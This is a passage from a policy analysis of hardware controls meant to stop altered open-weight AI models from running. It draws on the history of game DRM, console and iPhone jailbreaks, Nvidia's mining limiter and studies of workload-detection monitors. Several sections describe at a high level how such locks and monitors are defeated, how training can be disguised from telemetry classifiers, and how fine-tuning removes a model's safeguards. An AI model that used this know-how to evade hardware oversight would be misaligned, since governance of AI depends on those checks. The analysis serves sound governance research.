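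William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, used this variation to estimate what the protection was worth. Simply comparing cracked and uncracked games could mislead, because crackers might prefer the most popular games. But TechSpot reports that Volckmann found no feature, including popularity, price and genre, that reliably predicted how quickly a game would be cracked once crackers were interested in it. He could therefore treat the timing as random. The study covered 86 games released on the online shop Steam between 2014 and 2022. Publishers rarely disclose weekly sales, so he estimated them from the number of user reviews and players, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*.

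If crackers broke Denuvo's copy protection in the first week, the game lost about 20% of its total revenue. The loss was about 5% if they took six weeks and practically zero if they took twelve. On average, Denuvo protected about 15% of revenue. Many large publishers therefore remove it some months after launch, when it has little revenue left to protect and still annoys customers who blame it for slowing their games down.

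The estimates are reliable only if reviews and player counts are a fair guide to sales and the timing is as random as it looks. Still, they are much better evidence than most of the debate about piracy has relied on, and they show that copy protection that lasts three months can pay for itself.

Denuvo has recently found it much harder to provide those three months. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) recounts that pirates developed a general bypass at the end of 2025. In 2026 they used it to release some games on the day they came out. Using the bypass meant switching off some of Windows' security features, which deterred more cautious people. But an anonymous cracker known as voices38 was also removing Denuvo in the traditional way, without that drawback. *A Denuvo Game From 2026 Has Been Fully Cracked By Pirates* (Flores, 2026) reports that *Resident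 Evil Requiem* lasted 41 days against this method. *Lego Batman Is The First Day One Denuvo Game Cracked In 2026* (Flores, 2026) reports that *Lego Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight*, released in May, lasted less than a day. At one point in 2026, TheGamer's *There Are No More Remaining Uncracked Denuvo Games* reported that pirates had cracked or bypassed every Denuvo game then on sale.

If Volckmann's estimates still hold, publishers' games now often fall in the 20% row rather than the 5% row. Denuvo and the publisher 2K have reportedly responded by making some single-player games check in online every 14 days (Craig, *Denuvo reportedly adds mandatory 14-day online checks*). This requirement is close to an operating licence for a game, and it likewise depends on the customer's own machine.

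### Convenience

Biddle and colleagues advised companies to treat piracy as a competitor. A song sold with DRM costs more than a pirated copy and is a worse product because of its restrictions, and stronger DRM makes it worse still. They thought sellers had to compete on convenience and low cost, and would probably earn more from unprotected files. Some software had already lost sales because it needed a physical key plugged into the computer, and customers had rejected DivX, a scheme for renting films on restricted discs.

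The music industry eventually took much the same course. By 2009 Apple was selling songs from all the major labels without DRM, and subscription services then made finding a song legally easier than pirating it. Those services do use DRM, but most subscribers never notice it. Prices, phones and lawsuits also changed over the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the decline in music piracy came from convenience. But DRM can't have caused much of the decline, since the same songs were on sale without it.

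A hosted AI model has similar attractions. It is usually faster and more capable than anything that runs on a laptop, and it needs no installation, so many people who could download a model never do. The comparison does not hold for people who want an altered model. Spotify offers the same songs as the pirates, but a hosted model with working safeguards does not give the answers that people remove safeguards to get.

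### What the law added

Because technical locks alone didn't prevent copying, the US Congress made it illegal to break them. Section 1201 of US copyright law is part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Its two main bans, set out in full in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, are on circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and on making, importing, selling or otherwise supplying a tool designed mainly for circumvention. The law makes exceptions for purposes such as security testing, encryption research and making programs work together, and the Librarian of Congress can exempt further uses every three years.

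The ban on tools had a clear effect on companies. The American firm 321 Studios sold about a million copies of its DVD-copying software before a court ruled against it in 2004, and it closed that year. In 2009 another court stopped RealNetworks from selling a program that copied DVDs to a customer's own computer, even though the program added a new layer of DRM to the copy. Meanwhile anyone could get free programs that did the same job. The law kept DVD-copying products out of shops and stopped respectable manufacturers from advertising the feature, but people who were prepared to look for a copying program could still find one.

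The law has been less effective against people with no business to lose. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* reports that Denuvo sued voices38 over 26 games in September 2026, apparently its first case against a cracker in a US court. The court let Denuvo demand records from Discord, Reddit and Valve, which owns Steam. Discord had no name, email address or phone number, and Reddit refused, raising eleven objections. Valve handed over records for seven accounts, which had seven different email addresses and billing and login data that pointed to several countries. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* reports that by November Denuvo still hadn't identified voices38, who was still releasing cracks.

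After Denuvo's owner went to court to identify voices38, however, a group called DenuvOwO took fright and announced that it was stopping (Sobiraj, 2026, *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*). Some years earlier, the Bulgarian authorities had stopped another prominent cracker, Voksi, after a complaint from Denuvo. Very few people have the skill to do this work, so arresting or scaring off one of them can slow cracking for a while. The games industry's trade association has asked the US government to list voices38 as a notorious piracy market in their own right, because so many pirate sites depend on this one source.

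Section 1201 as written would probably not protect a lock on AI chips. It covers measures that require the copyright owner's authority for access to a work, and the developer of an open-weight model has already given everyone access. A chipmaker might argue that the lock protects its own copyrighted firmware, but governments that wanted a dependable ban on unlocking chips would need to pass one.

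Lawmakers would also need to require the lock. Section 1201 doesn't oblige manufacturers to design products that respond to any particular protection measure, with one exception. Congress gave manufacturers of video cassette recorders 18 months to make their machines respond to a signal that spoiled copies of protected tapes. This is a precedent for compulsory copy control in consumer hardware, but a narrow one. The law exempted professional recorders and previously owned recorders, and it forbade broadcasters to use the signal on ordinary free television. A law with comparable exemptions for AI accelerators would not cover data centres or second-hand GPUs.

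### What carries over to public weights

The techniques that worked best for the film industry after a leak have no equivalent for weights that are already public. AACS revocation stopped compromised players from playing later discs, and a streaming service can refuse to send new films to a device it no longer trusts. Both protect only films that the company has not yet handed over, so an AI developer could use similar techniques only for a future model.

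A lock on the chip can also delay the use of a model, but the delay would be less valuable than it is for a game. A game earns most of its money in the first few weeks, so a lock that holds for twelve weeks provides nearly all of its possible benefit. An accelerator might be in use for five years, so twelve weeks would be less than 5% of its life, and its owner could still run the same public model once the lock was broken. A short delay would help mainly if defenders used it, for example to fix the security flaws that a new model was good at finding.

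Copy protection's ability to deter casual users carries over better to AI chips. Most people who copied DVDs did so only once they had an easy program, and many people never copied them at all. If each chip had to be physically modified to unlock it, most owners would leave it locked. A firmware flaw would quickly remove that advantage, as the general bypass did for Denuvo.

Pressure on companies looks like the part of copy protection that would carry over most reliably to public weights, because it never depended on the content being secret. A law against supplying unlocked chips could keep them out of ordinary shops, as section 1201 did with DVD copiers, and cloud companies would be as reluctant to break it as electronics firms were. Biddle and colleagues likewise observed that corporate customers mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks. A law against unlocked chips would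 have much less effect on an individual who already has the weights and a suitable machine, and who sells nothing.

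## How well have locked devices held against their owners?

A hardware control depends entirely on the lock itself when neither the law nor an employer puts pressure on the user. Game consoles and iPhones are the nearest precedent for a chip that blocks unapproved AI models. They run only software that the manufacturer has signed, and their owners can attack them at home for as long as they like.

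### How the lock works

Consoles and iPhones use secure boot, in which each piece of software checks the signature on the next. Code in the boot ROM, a small read-only memory inside the processor, makes the first check, as *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026) describes. The operating system makes the final check, on each game or app. The manufacturer keeps the private signing key to itself, so reading the public key inside the device doesn't help anyone forge a signature.

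The device then has to prevent the owner from changing software that has already passed the check. Many consoles do this with a hypervisor, a small program that supervises the operating system. The device also has to reject old versions of its own software, because they contain flaws that the maker later fixed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this roll-back protection critical for any firmware rules that change over time.

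Nobody, including the manufacturer, can alter the boot ROM after the chip leaves the factory, which is why everything else can rely on it. It also means that a flaw in the boot ROM lasts as long as the device, whereas the manufacturer can fix a flaw in the operating system with an update.

A model allowlist would add a step to this sequence. After checking its own firmware, the chip would check the signature on the weights and run them only if the signature is valid.

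### Consoles and phones

The locks on six well-known devices lasted for very different lengths of time.

| Device | On sale from | First major defeat | Time it held | Could the maker repair units already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | November 2001 | 2002 | Less than a year | No |
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | 2006 for copied discs, 2011 for a lasting way to run any software | About six months, then nearly six years | Not fully |
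| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | December 2010 | Four years | Partly |
| iPhone | June 2007 | Summer 2007 | Weeks | Usually, but not the boot ROM flaws published in 2019 and 2026 |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | Over 12 years | No |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 13 months | No |

The first Xbox's security failed because a secret key passed between two chips on its circuit board. Andrew Huang, an MIT graduate student, recovered the key with inexpensive equipment. Microsoft changed the start-up code in later consoles, but hobbyists defeated the new version too. People bought modification chips to play copied games, and by 2003 some owners were unlocking their consoles with software alone.

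Later designers moved the secrets inside the processor, where they are harder to reach. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), a review of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, reports that the parts an attacker has to reach on a board are a hundred to a million times larger than those inside a chip. A soldering iron may be enough to attack the board, while altering the chip takes expensive laboratory equipment and far more reverse engineering.

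The Xbox 360 followed this approach, so pirates tampered with the disc drive instead of the processor. Their consoles ran copied games but still could not run unsigned software. In November 2009 Microsoft cut off hundreds of thousands of modified consoles from its online service. Two years later hackers found a way to run any software, but it required delicate physical work on each console. Rob (2026), in *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years*, reports that a developer called Grimdoomer has since released a lasting modification that needs only software.

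Sony made the PlayStation 3's signatures incorrectly, which allowed outsiders to work out private keys and sign any software they wanted, and the console would accept it as Sony's own. In 2011 Sony changed the checks in an update that it required for online play, but consoles that stayed on the old software still accepted software signed by outsiders. Sony also sued George Hotz, the hacker who had published a key, and settled within months.

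The Switch's flaw was in the boot ROM of its main processor, an Nvidia chip. Nintendo had already sold nearly 18 million consoles and could correct the chip only in new ones. It banned modified consoles from its online services, and US prosecutors pursued a group that sold modification devices. One member, Gary Bowser, was sentenced to 40 months in prison in 2022.

For more than twelve years the Xbox One looked like the exception. According to Harrison and colleagues, its designers expected attacks on "every exposed pin" of the circuit board but didn't worry about tampering with the chip itself, because that would cost more than several video games. A Microsoft security director called it the most secure product the company had ever made, according to OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft’s “Most Secure Product Ever”*.

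That record ended in March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a physical attack on the boot ROM. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes it as the first to succeed at that level. Owners can now run unsigned software at every level of the system, and Microsoft can't fix the flaw with an update. Harrison and colleagues would class this as an attack on the board, since it leaves the silicon intact. It didn't require altering the chip, which the designers may have been right to consider too expensive.

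However, TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that the hack works only on the original model, not on the One S or One X, and requires complicated physical work on each console. Microsoft had stopped making every version of the Xbox One by the end of 2020, so the lock held for more than five years after production ended. A lock that strong would also outlast most AI accelerators.

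Apple has relied much more on fixing flaws after they are found. Hackers first unlocked the iPhone within weeks of its release, and people have kept finding new ways to "jailbreak" it. Apple usually fixes the flaw in the next update, so each method works on fewer phones over time. But it can't update the boot ROM, the startup code built into the chip. A boot ROM flaw called checkm8, published in 2019, affected every iPhone from the 4S to the X. In June 2026 researchers published another boot ROM flaw, in the A12 and A13 chips that Apple introduced in 2018 and 2019. *Your aging iPhone might be vulnerable to a flaw Apple can't patch* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the only remedy is a phone with a newer processor.

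This newer flaw is difficult to exploit and requires physical access to the phone, according to *Apple users told to watch out for 'unpatchable' iPhone security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026). That limits remote attacks, but it is much less help to a company trying to restrain the owner, who always has physical access. Updates aren't completely reliable either. In November 2026, hackers demonstrated a jailbreak that survived an update to iOS 27.2, even with Apple's strict Lockdown Mode on, according to *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (AppleInsider, 2026).

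A single component can resist attack for decades without protecting the whole device. *Modder Finally Defeats Sony's Legendary 26-Year-Old PS2 Security Chip* (Leong, 2026) describes four years of work to crack a security chip in the PlayStation 2. But people had been playing copied games on that console since the early 2000s by bypassing the chip.

### Attackers now have AI

Most of these records date from before attackers could use AI to find flaws. In October 2026, a developer known as pepsipu demonstrated a partial jailbreak of the Switch 2, 16 months after its launch. *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex helped. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) argues that there is a wider trend, in which amateurs with AI tools are eroding the idea of a locked console.

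The Switch 2's defences still limited the damage. *Nintendo's Switch 2 Console Has Been Jailbroken In Record Time* (Parreno, 2026) reports that the jailbreak lets people modify games, but not play copied games or run a large language model. Nintendo also reacted quickly. It appears to have withdrawn the app that the jailbreak relied on, and an update had apparently fixed the flaw by 10 November, according to *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (Doolan, 2026).

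This is one case, and pepsipu is evidently skilled, so it's hard to say how much the AI contributed. Manufacturers can also use AI to find flaws before a chip goes on sale, but they can't repair its boot ROM after it is sold, and attackers can try again with each new model. Twelve years therefore seems an optimistic estimate for a lock designed today.

### Why some locks lasted

The Xbox One and recent iPhones have several things in common besides good engineering, and AI accelerators share only some of them.

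Secure Boot on PCs shows what can happen when no single company controls the chip, the operating system and the approval of software. Microsoft invented it, but many companies make the computers and the software that starts them. Researchers at the security firm ESET found 11 pieces of start-up software, at least one dating from 2013, that were known to be defective but still carried a valid Microsoft signature. Even a novice could use them to get round Secure Boot, which had been easy to bypass for 13 of its 14 years, according to Ars Technica's *Microsoft’s Secure Boot has been broken for a decade* (2026).

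Nvidia is somewhere in between. It designs its accelerators, their firmware and the main software for programming them, but other companies build many of the servers and customers write their own programs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also have chip projects. It describes this variety as an advantage, because a flaw in one design would not compromise the others. This helps against someone who needs 100,000 chips, but a person with a downloaded model needs only one chip that will run it.

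Console and phone makers can also persuade people to install updates, because anyone who refuses them will eventually lose online play, new games or apps. People running public weights lack that incentive, since the weights will run on old firmware for years. The security module that CNAS proposes would create one, provided that the module itself isn't defeated, but it wouldn't repair a flaw in the boot ROM.

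Manufacturers can also punish owners for modifying their devices. Besides the bans, Microsoft warns in Xbox's licence terms that a console may become permanently unusable if its owner tries to bypass its technical limits (Kasiya, 2026, *Can Microsoft Brick Your Xbox Series X?*). A company with a large order of accelerators would worry about losing its warranty and technical support, but someone running a model offline on a second-hand card has very little to lose.

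Finally, hobbyists and pirates had unusually little to gain from breaking the Xbox One. From 2016 anyone could pay about $19 to put an ordinary console into developer mode and run their own programs on it. Most of its big games were also available on PC, where pirates could copy them more easily.

The PlayStation 3 may have benefited from the same effect. Sony let owners install Linux until April 2010, and the hackers who exposed Sony's signing mistake that December argued that Linux support was why the console had gone so long without being broken. The timing fits their argument, but Sony withdrew Linux partly because Hotz had already used it in an attack, so some people were clearly trying to break the console before then.

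If an AI chip that refused unapproved models also blocked harmless fine-tuning, skilled hobbyists would have a reason to break the lock, and their work would also help criminals. A cheap, quick way to approve harmless models would give hobbyists less reason to break it, but somebody would have to examine each model.

More money is also at stake with AI chips. Rohlf accepts that the Secure Enclave, the iPhone's separate security processor, has largely held up in recent years, but he thinks it is a weak precedent because anyone trying to defeat an export control on AI chips would invest far more than people who jailbreak phones. Owners could profit directly from breaking Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, and it didn't last. A hobbyist can afford to ruin a few consoles but not a few $30,000 chips, so the price of data-centre accelerators offers some protection that gaming cards lack.

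### How much tampering must a chip withstand?

Whether a chip is tamper-proof depends on who is attacking it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls protection tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to defeat it, and only tamper-resistant if some do. Designs that react to an attack, such as the flexHEG enclosure, are tamper-respondent.

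CNAS distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very worried about being caught. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and don't care about being caught. CNAS thinks tamper-evident chips could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware.

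A person running a public model at home has a small budget, like the attackers in the first setting, but no more reason to hide than those in the third, because nobody will inspect their computer.

Ansari sorts attackers by resources instead. Companies trying to avoid licence fees or reporting rules would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks, which existing techniques can in principle address. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack some chips physically, using equipment already on sale. States have laboratories that can alter the circuits inside a chip, but even they couldn't plausibly do this to thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari worries more that a state would plant a weakness during design or manufacture, putting it in every chip from the production line.

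Ansari concludes that governments should aim for tamper-evident hardware and inspections like those the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out at nuclear sites. A state could still attack its own chips, but it would risk leaving evidence. Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. Suppose a data centre has modified 1% of its 10,000 accelerators. If inspectors check 300 at random and always recognise a modified one, their chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

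This seems a sensible standard for a treaty between states. It depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are and being allowed in to check them. Neither is likely for millions of gaming cards in private homes, so those cards would have to resist tampering without inspections.

Current chips aren't built to resist their owners. According to a RAND report that Ansari cites, the H100's security features don't protect the GPU's operation from physical attack. Nvidia designed them for cloud computing, where the attacker usually doesn't own the machine. Researchers have also repeatedly broken the trusted execution environments in ordinary processors.

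Smaller devices, such as smartcards, payment terminals and the modules that banks use to store keys, can be better protected. But an AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts and exchanges data with other chips at very high speed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that the cooling and data connections must pass through any protective enclosure.

An enclosure that reacts to tampering must also avoid false alarms. If each chip had one false alarm every 100 years on average, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about two a week. If every alarm permanently disabled a $30,000 chip, the losses would be $3 million a year, or 1% of the chips' purchase price. A company might accept that if the law required it, but would have little reason to do so voluntarily.

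Frequent chip replacement gives designers one advantage. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* assumes that accelerators last about three years, or that new generations arrive every two, so attackers have to start again fairly often. This helps against developers who need the newest chips to train frontier models, but it matters less for public weights, because a four-year-old chip with a known flaw can still run them. Meanwhile, the tools for attacking chips, including electron microscopes, are becoming cheaper.

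### One defeat for every chip, or one for each

Rohlf's test is whether attackers have to pay again for every chip. This is a better guide to how many chips will end up unlocked than the cost of the first successful attack, which is only weakly related to that number.

Suppose that finding a defeat costs *F* and applying it to each chip costs *c*. Unlocking *n* chips then costs

*F* + *cn*.

Suppose *F* is $1 million, which pays for a small team of specialists for a few years. If the flaw is in firmware that every chip shares, exploiting it might cost $1 per chip. If someone has to remove each chip and work on it, the cost might be $2,000 per chip.

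| Kind of defeat | Cost to the first attacker, 8 chips | Cost to the first attacker, 10,000 chips | Cost of each further chip once the method is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in shared firmware | About $1 million | About $1 million | $1 |
| Physical work on each chip | About $1 million | $21 million | $2,000 |

For a first attacker who wants only one server's worth of chips, the two kinds of defeat cost about the same, because research makes up nearly all of the cost. The costs differ when someone wants thousands of chips, or when other people copy the method. A defeat that cost $1 per chip would spread to anyone who could follow instructions, but one that cost $2,000 would double the price of a $2,000 gaming card, and most people would probably leave the lock alone.

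The same $2,000 adds only 7% to the price of a $30,000 data-centre accelerator. That extra cost alone wouldn't stop a large secret project, which would already be paying $300 million for 10,000 chips. Labour might be a bigger obstacle. At four hours per chip, the work would take 40,000 hours, or 20 people for a year, and each additional person could expose the project. If the work also destroyed one chip in ten, the losses would add about $3,300 per surviving chip, which is more than the work itself costs. Tamper-respondent designs help mainly by making such damage more likely.

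Some evidence suggests that physical work on this scale can be practical. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt gaming cards for use in AI data centres. These cases show that people will modify expensive cards in bulk when it pays, though the workers didn't have to defeat a tamper-proof enclosure.

Even if unlocking each chip is expensive, that does little to stop people from sharing unlocked chips. Eight modified accelerators could serve a large public model over the internet. If 1,000 occasional users split the $16,000 cost of unlocking them, each would pay $16. But they would have to trust the operator with everything they typed, and the police would have only one server to find.

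Petrie's embedded off-switches would make physical attackers repeat their work on every chip. But the thousands of security blocks share one design. If it contained a logical flaw that attackers could exploit without touching the hardware, the cost of an attack might fall back to about $1 per chip.

A defeat can also become cheaper over time, as it did for the Xbox 360 when software replaced the physical work. AI may reduce the initial cost too. If *F* fell from $1 million to $10,000, many small groups could afford to look for their own defeat instead of waiting for someone else to publish one.

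### Near perfection or a higher price?

Rohlf thinks a control on AI chips must be nearly perfect to be worth much in the long run. He assumes that states will find any flaw in the control, because they will buy many chips to practise on, extract the firmware and perhaps steal its source code. The manufacturer may then struggle to fix the flaw, because the people who have the chips don't want it fixed.

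Ansari replies, in effect, that this standard is too high, because protection only has to make evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and detectable when states do it. Banks and shops rely on payment terminals even though a good laboratory could probably defeat them, because doing so would rarely be worth the trouble.

Ansari is clearly right about companies, which have auditors and a supplier to answer to, and a tamper-evident seal may be enough for them. The same goes for states that have agreed to inspections. A state that hasn't agreed to them is in the position Rohlf describes, at least if it needs only a few chips or finds a flaw it can exploit on every chip.

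It is less clear what criminals and skilled individuals would lose by complying. An altered public model may have no legal equivalent, so complying means giving it up. How much they will pay to unlock a chip depends on how much they want the model and on the price of an older card without a lock. If such a card costs $700, a lock that costs $2,000 to defeat is enough to make them buy the older card instead, and a stronger lock would make no difference until old cards become scarce. But a group that needs a large model and expects to earn $100,000 from it would willingly pay the $2,000 per chip.

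For casual users, Ansari is right if unlocking a chip takes physical work. If it takes only software, Rohlf is right, because a single published program could unlock every card of that type.

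## Can a chip tell which model it is running?

Even a hardware control that nobody could bypass would be useless unless the chip could distinguish the models it should block from everything else it runs. The closest thing to a real test is Nvidia's 2021 attempt to make some of its consumer gaming GPUs detect and slow down mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

At the time, Ethereum paid people to run a repetitive calculation that GPUs did well, and miners bought so many cards that gamers struggled to find any. In February 2021 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that halved its Ethereum mining speed without slowing games. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, put an unrestricted card's profit at around $5 a day. At that rate, a card bought at Nvidia's list price of $329 would pay for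 itself in a little over two months. At half the profit it would take more than four, which gave miners a reason to buy something else.

Nvidia's head of communications, Bryan Del Rizzo, said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*.

Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally removed much of the limiter. A test driver it released in March included internal development code that switched the limiter off in some configurations. The card accepted the driver because Nvidia's signature on it was genuine. Nvidia withdrew the file, but other sites already had copies, and the driver had no expiry date. Smith notes that every earlier driver for the card had included the limiter, so until then miners had no unrestricted version to go back to. The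 damage was partial because the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and some of the other checks still worked.

Nvidia later added the limiter to new versions of its more expensive cards, several of which had first gone on sale without it. Tom's Hardware thought Nvidia couldn't have added it to cards people already owned without a major uproar. Developers of mining software then gradually got around the limiter. One program restored cards to about 70% of full speed. In May 2022 another reached 100% on the RTX 3080 Ti, although users of other cards reported mixed results, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. That September, Ethereum changed how it confirms transactions and stopped paying miners, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

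Just before its final defeat, the limiter still slowed mining on an RTX 3080 Ti by about a quarter. That must have reduced what miners would pay for the card, though gamers were still waiting for affordable cards in 2022, and it's hard to say how much worse the shortage would have been without the limiter. Nvidia only needed to make its cards less attractive to miners than to gamers, and a partial slowdown can do that. A control on public weights would fail if it only slowed models by the same amount, because an answer that took 10 seconds would take about 13, and nobody would give up a model over that.

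Ethereum mining was also unusually easy to recognise. Every miner had to run the same published calculation, because the network would reject the result of any other. People who run AI models can change them, and often do.

### Exact and approximate matches

The most precise way to identify a model is to compute a cryptographic hash of its weights, a short code like the checksum in the Verified Open Weights scheme. With SHA-256, a common standard, two different files have about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of producing the same hash by accident. A hash can therefore reliably confirm that a model is exactly the one its developer released.

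A hash is a poor way to block a model, because changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. Rounding a model to 4 bits to fit it on a laptop changes nearly all the weights. So does some fine-tuning, whether it teaches the model Portuguese or removes its safeguards. Users also have to split the largest models across several chips, so no single chip holds all the weights needed to compute the hash. A list of banned hashes would miss every version that the authority maintaining it hadn't found yet, and a chip that was never online would not receive updates to the list.

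A looser match could tolerate small changes. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a chip might be able to measure how similar a model is to a known original and identify it as a descendant of GLM-5.2, for example. But harmful and harmless descendants would both match. Removing safeguards takes so little training that the result may well be closer to the original than a hospital's version trained on thousands of patient records. The amount the weights have changed is therefore not a measure of how dangerous the change was.

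Even if researchers found a pattern in the weights that models without safeguards tend to share, a check for it would still raise false alarms, and these would add up because most models are harmless. Suppose people load a million models a day, and 1 in 1,000 is one the authority wants to block. A check that catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 990 prohibited models and 9,990 permitted ones, so about ten of every eleven blocked models would be permitted. A stricter match would reduce the false alarms but miss more prohibited models.

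The harm from a false alarm depends on how easily it can be corrected. A bank that wrongly blocks a card payment can call the customer and fix the mistake in a few minutes. A GPU in someone's home would need a similar appeals process, with staff who could examine an unfamiliar model and decide whether to allow it. Until they did, the owner would be unable to use an expensive GPU for the work they bought it to do.

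### What an allowlist would block

An allowlist avoids the matching problem by blocking every model that its authority hasn't signed. The chip doesn't need a list of dangerous models or a measure of similarity, and it can work offline because the signature comes with the model. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* proposes certificates that would work roughly like this.

An allowlist burdens everyone whose model is not on it. Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models, most of them variants of a much smaller number of originals. If each model took an hour to examine, 1,000 people would need about a year to get through them all, and an hour is probably far too little to find out whether a model is safe. The authority could automatically approve variants that look harmless, but it would then need an automatic test for harmlessness, and the allowlist was supposed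 to avoid the need for one.

Mistaken approvals would also be hard to withdraw, as Nvidia found with its driver. The authority could give certificates an expiry date, which the driver lacked. But a chip that was never online would then need a clock its owner couldn't change, and people with acceptable models would have to keep renewing their certificates.

Requiring signed weights would also obstruct research. Weights change at every step of training, so a chip that accepted only signed weights couldn't train or fine-tune any model. Exempting training would require a reliable way to distinguish it from someone simply using an unapproved model, but each training step begins by running the model on some examples, which is essentially the same calculation as inference.

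A chip that enforces an allowlist of models would also have to tell models from other programs. Games, video editors and weather simulations use GPUs too, and some of them do large amounts of the same matrix arithmetic as AI models. The chip could avoid this problem by requiring a certificate for every program, as games consoles do, but then scientists would need permission to run their own simulations.

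### Recognising kinds of computation

A GPU's power use, temperature and memory use rise and fall in different patterns depending on the kind of work it is doing, and a program can learn to recognise these patterns. Researchers call this workload classification. It appeals to regulators because it doesn't require anyone to read a company's code or data.

The best-known result is an accuracy of 95%, which Ansari cites for software that identifies AI training. The original experiment measured how well software could tell different neural networks apart. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released records of 3,430 AI training jobs that researchers had run and labelled themselves. The jobs covered ten architectures, or basic designs of neural network, for images, language and graphs. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing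 Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) then used seven readings from each GPU to identify the network, and was right just over 95% of the time. The experiment could not show whether the method separates AI from other work, because every job was AI, and nobody tried to disguise a job.

The original question is in one respect more relevant to public weights than the one people usually associate with the figure. A GPU's behaviour can reveal the design of the network it is running. But fine-tuning normally leaves the design and the calculations unchanged, so there is no obvious reason why a GPU's temperature or power use would reveal which version of a model it is running.

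*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons for caution about using such results in practice. The researchers who produced them mostly generated their own data, using more standardised software than a cloud company would encounter and only a few hardware configurations. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each false alarm meant reporting a customer to a regulator.

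Two studies from 2026 are much better tests of whether software can detect training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the latest data-centre accelerators. The runs included AI training, inference and other work such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. Their program separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. They also spent five rounds disguising training as other work and improving the program in response. The program detected training 43% to 87% of the time under the hardest disguises, which were new to it.

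Training is hard to hide because it needs about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text. The GPU must also calculate how to adjust each weight. Someone can spread out this extra computation or mix it with other work, but can't avoid it.

However, the program mistook other work for training about 3% of the time. A data centre running 10,000 inference jobs and no training would get roughly 300 false alarms. The results also depend on untampered readings, but these come from software that the GPU's owner controls. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that any real scheme would need hardware to protect the readings, which brings back the difficulties of securing hardware against its owner.

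An inspector could take the readings from outside instead. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 accelerator and recorded the current in five-second samples. Their program used these samples to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not been given before. The owner's software can't falsify what the probe records. But somebody has to install the probe and stop the owner from interfering with it, probably by monitoring the site continuously. Gargiulo and Kulp have also tested the method on only one GPU so far.

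Gargiulo and Kulp also tried disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. The largest slowdown would stretch a three-month training run to nearly ten months, a serious delay for a company trying to build a frontier model in secret. It would stretch ten minutes of fine-tuning to only about half an hour, so this physical limit on disguise hardly affects someone making a small change to a public model.

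These are good results for a treaty on training, and they resolve much of Ansari's objection that nobody had systematically tested the method against evasion. They help much less with public weights, because the method works well partly because it doesn't distinguish between models. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 open-weight models, and a classifier with a perfect score on their test would give all 17 the same label whenever they were doing inference.

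Chips that can run models but can't practically train them would prevent their owners from fine-tuning away a model's safeguards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that such chips may be extremely difficult or effectively impossible to make, especially since researchers might find new training methods that work on them. Developing and testing one would take at least two years. Even a perfect version would run a model that somebody else had altered on a different chip and posted online.

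### "Good AI" and "bad AI"

Lennart Heim, who led the work on *Governing Through the Cloud*, has pointed out that no hardware mechanism can separate "good AI" from "bad AI". This is a stronger objection than the difficulty of matching weights, because a chip that could identify every model, including every altered version, might still be unable to identify a dangerous use.

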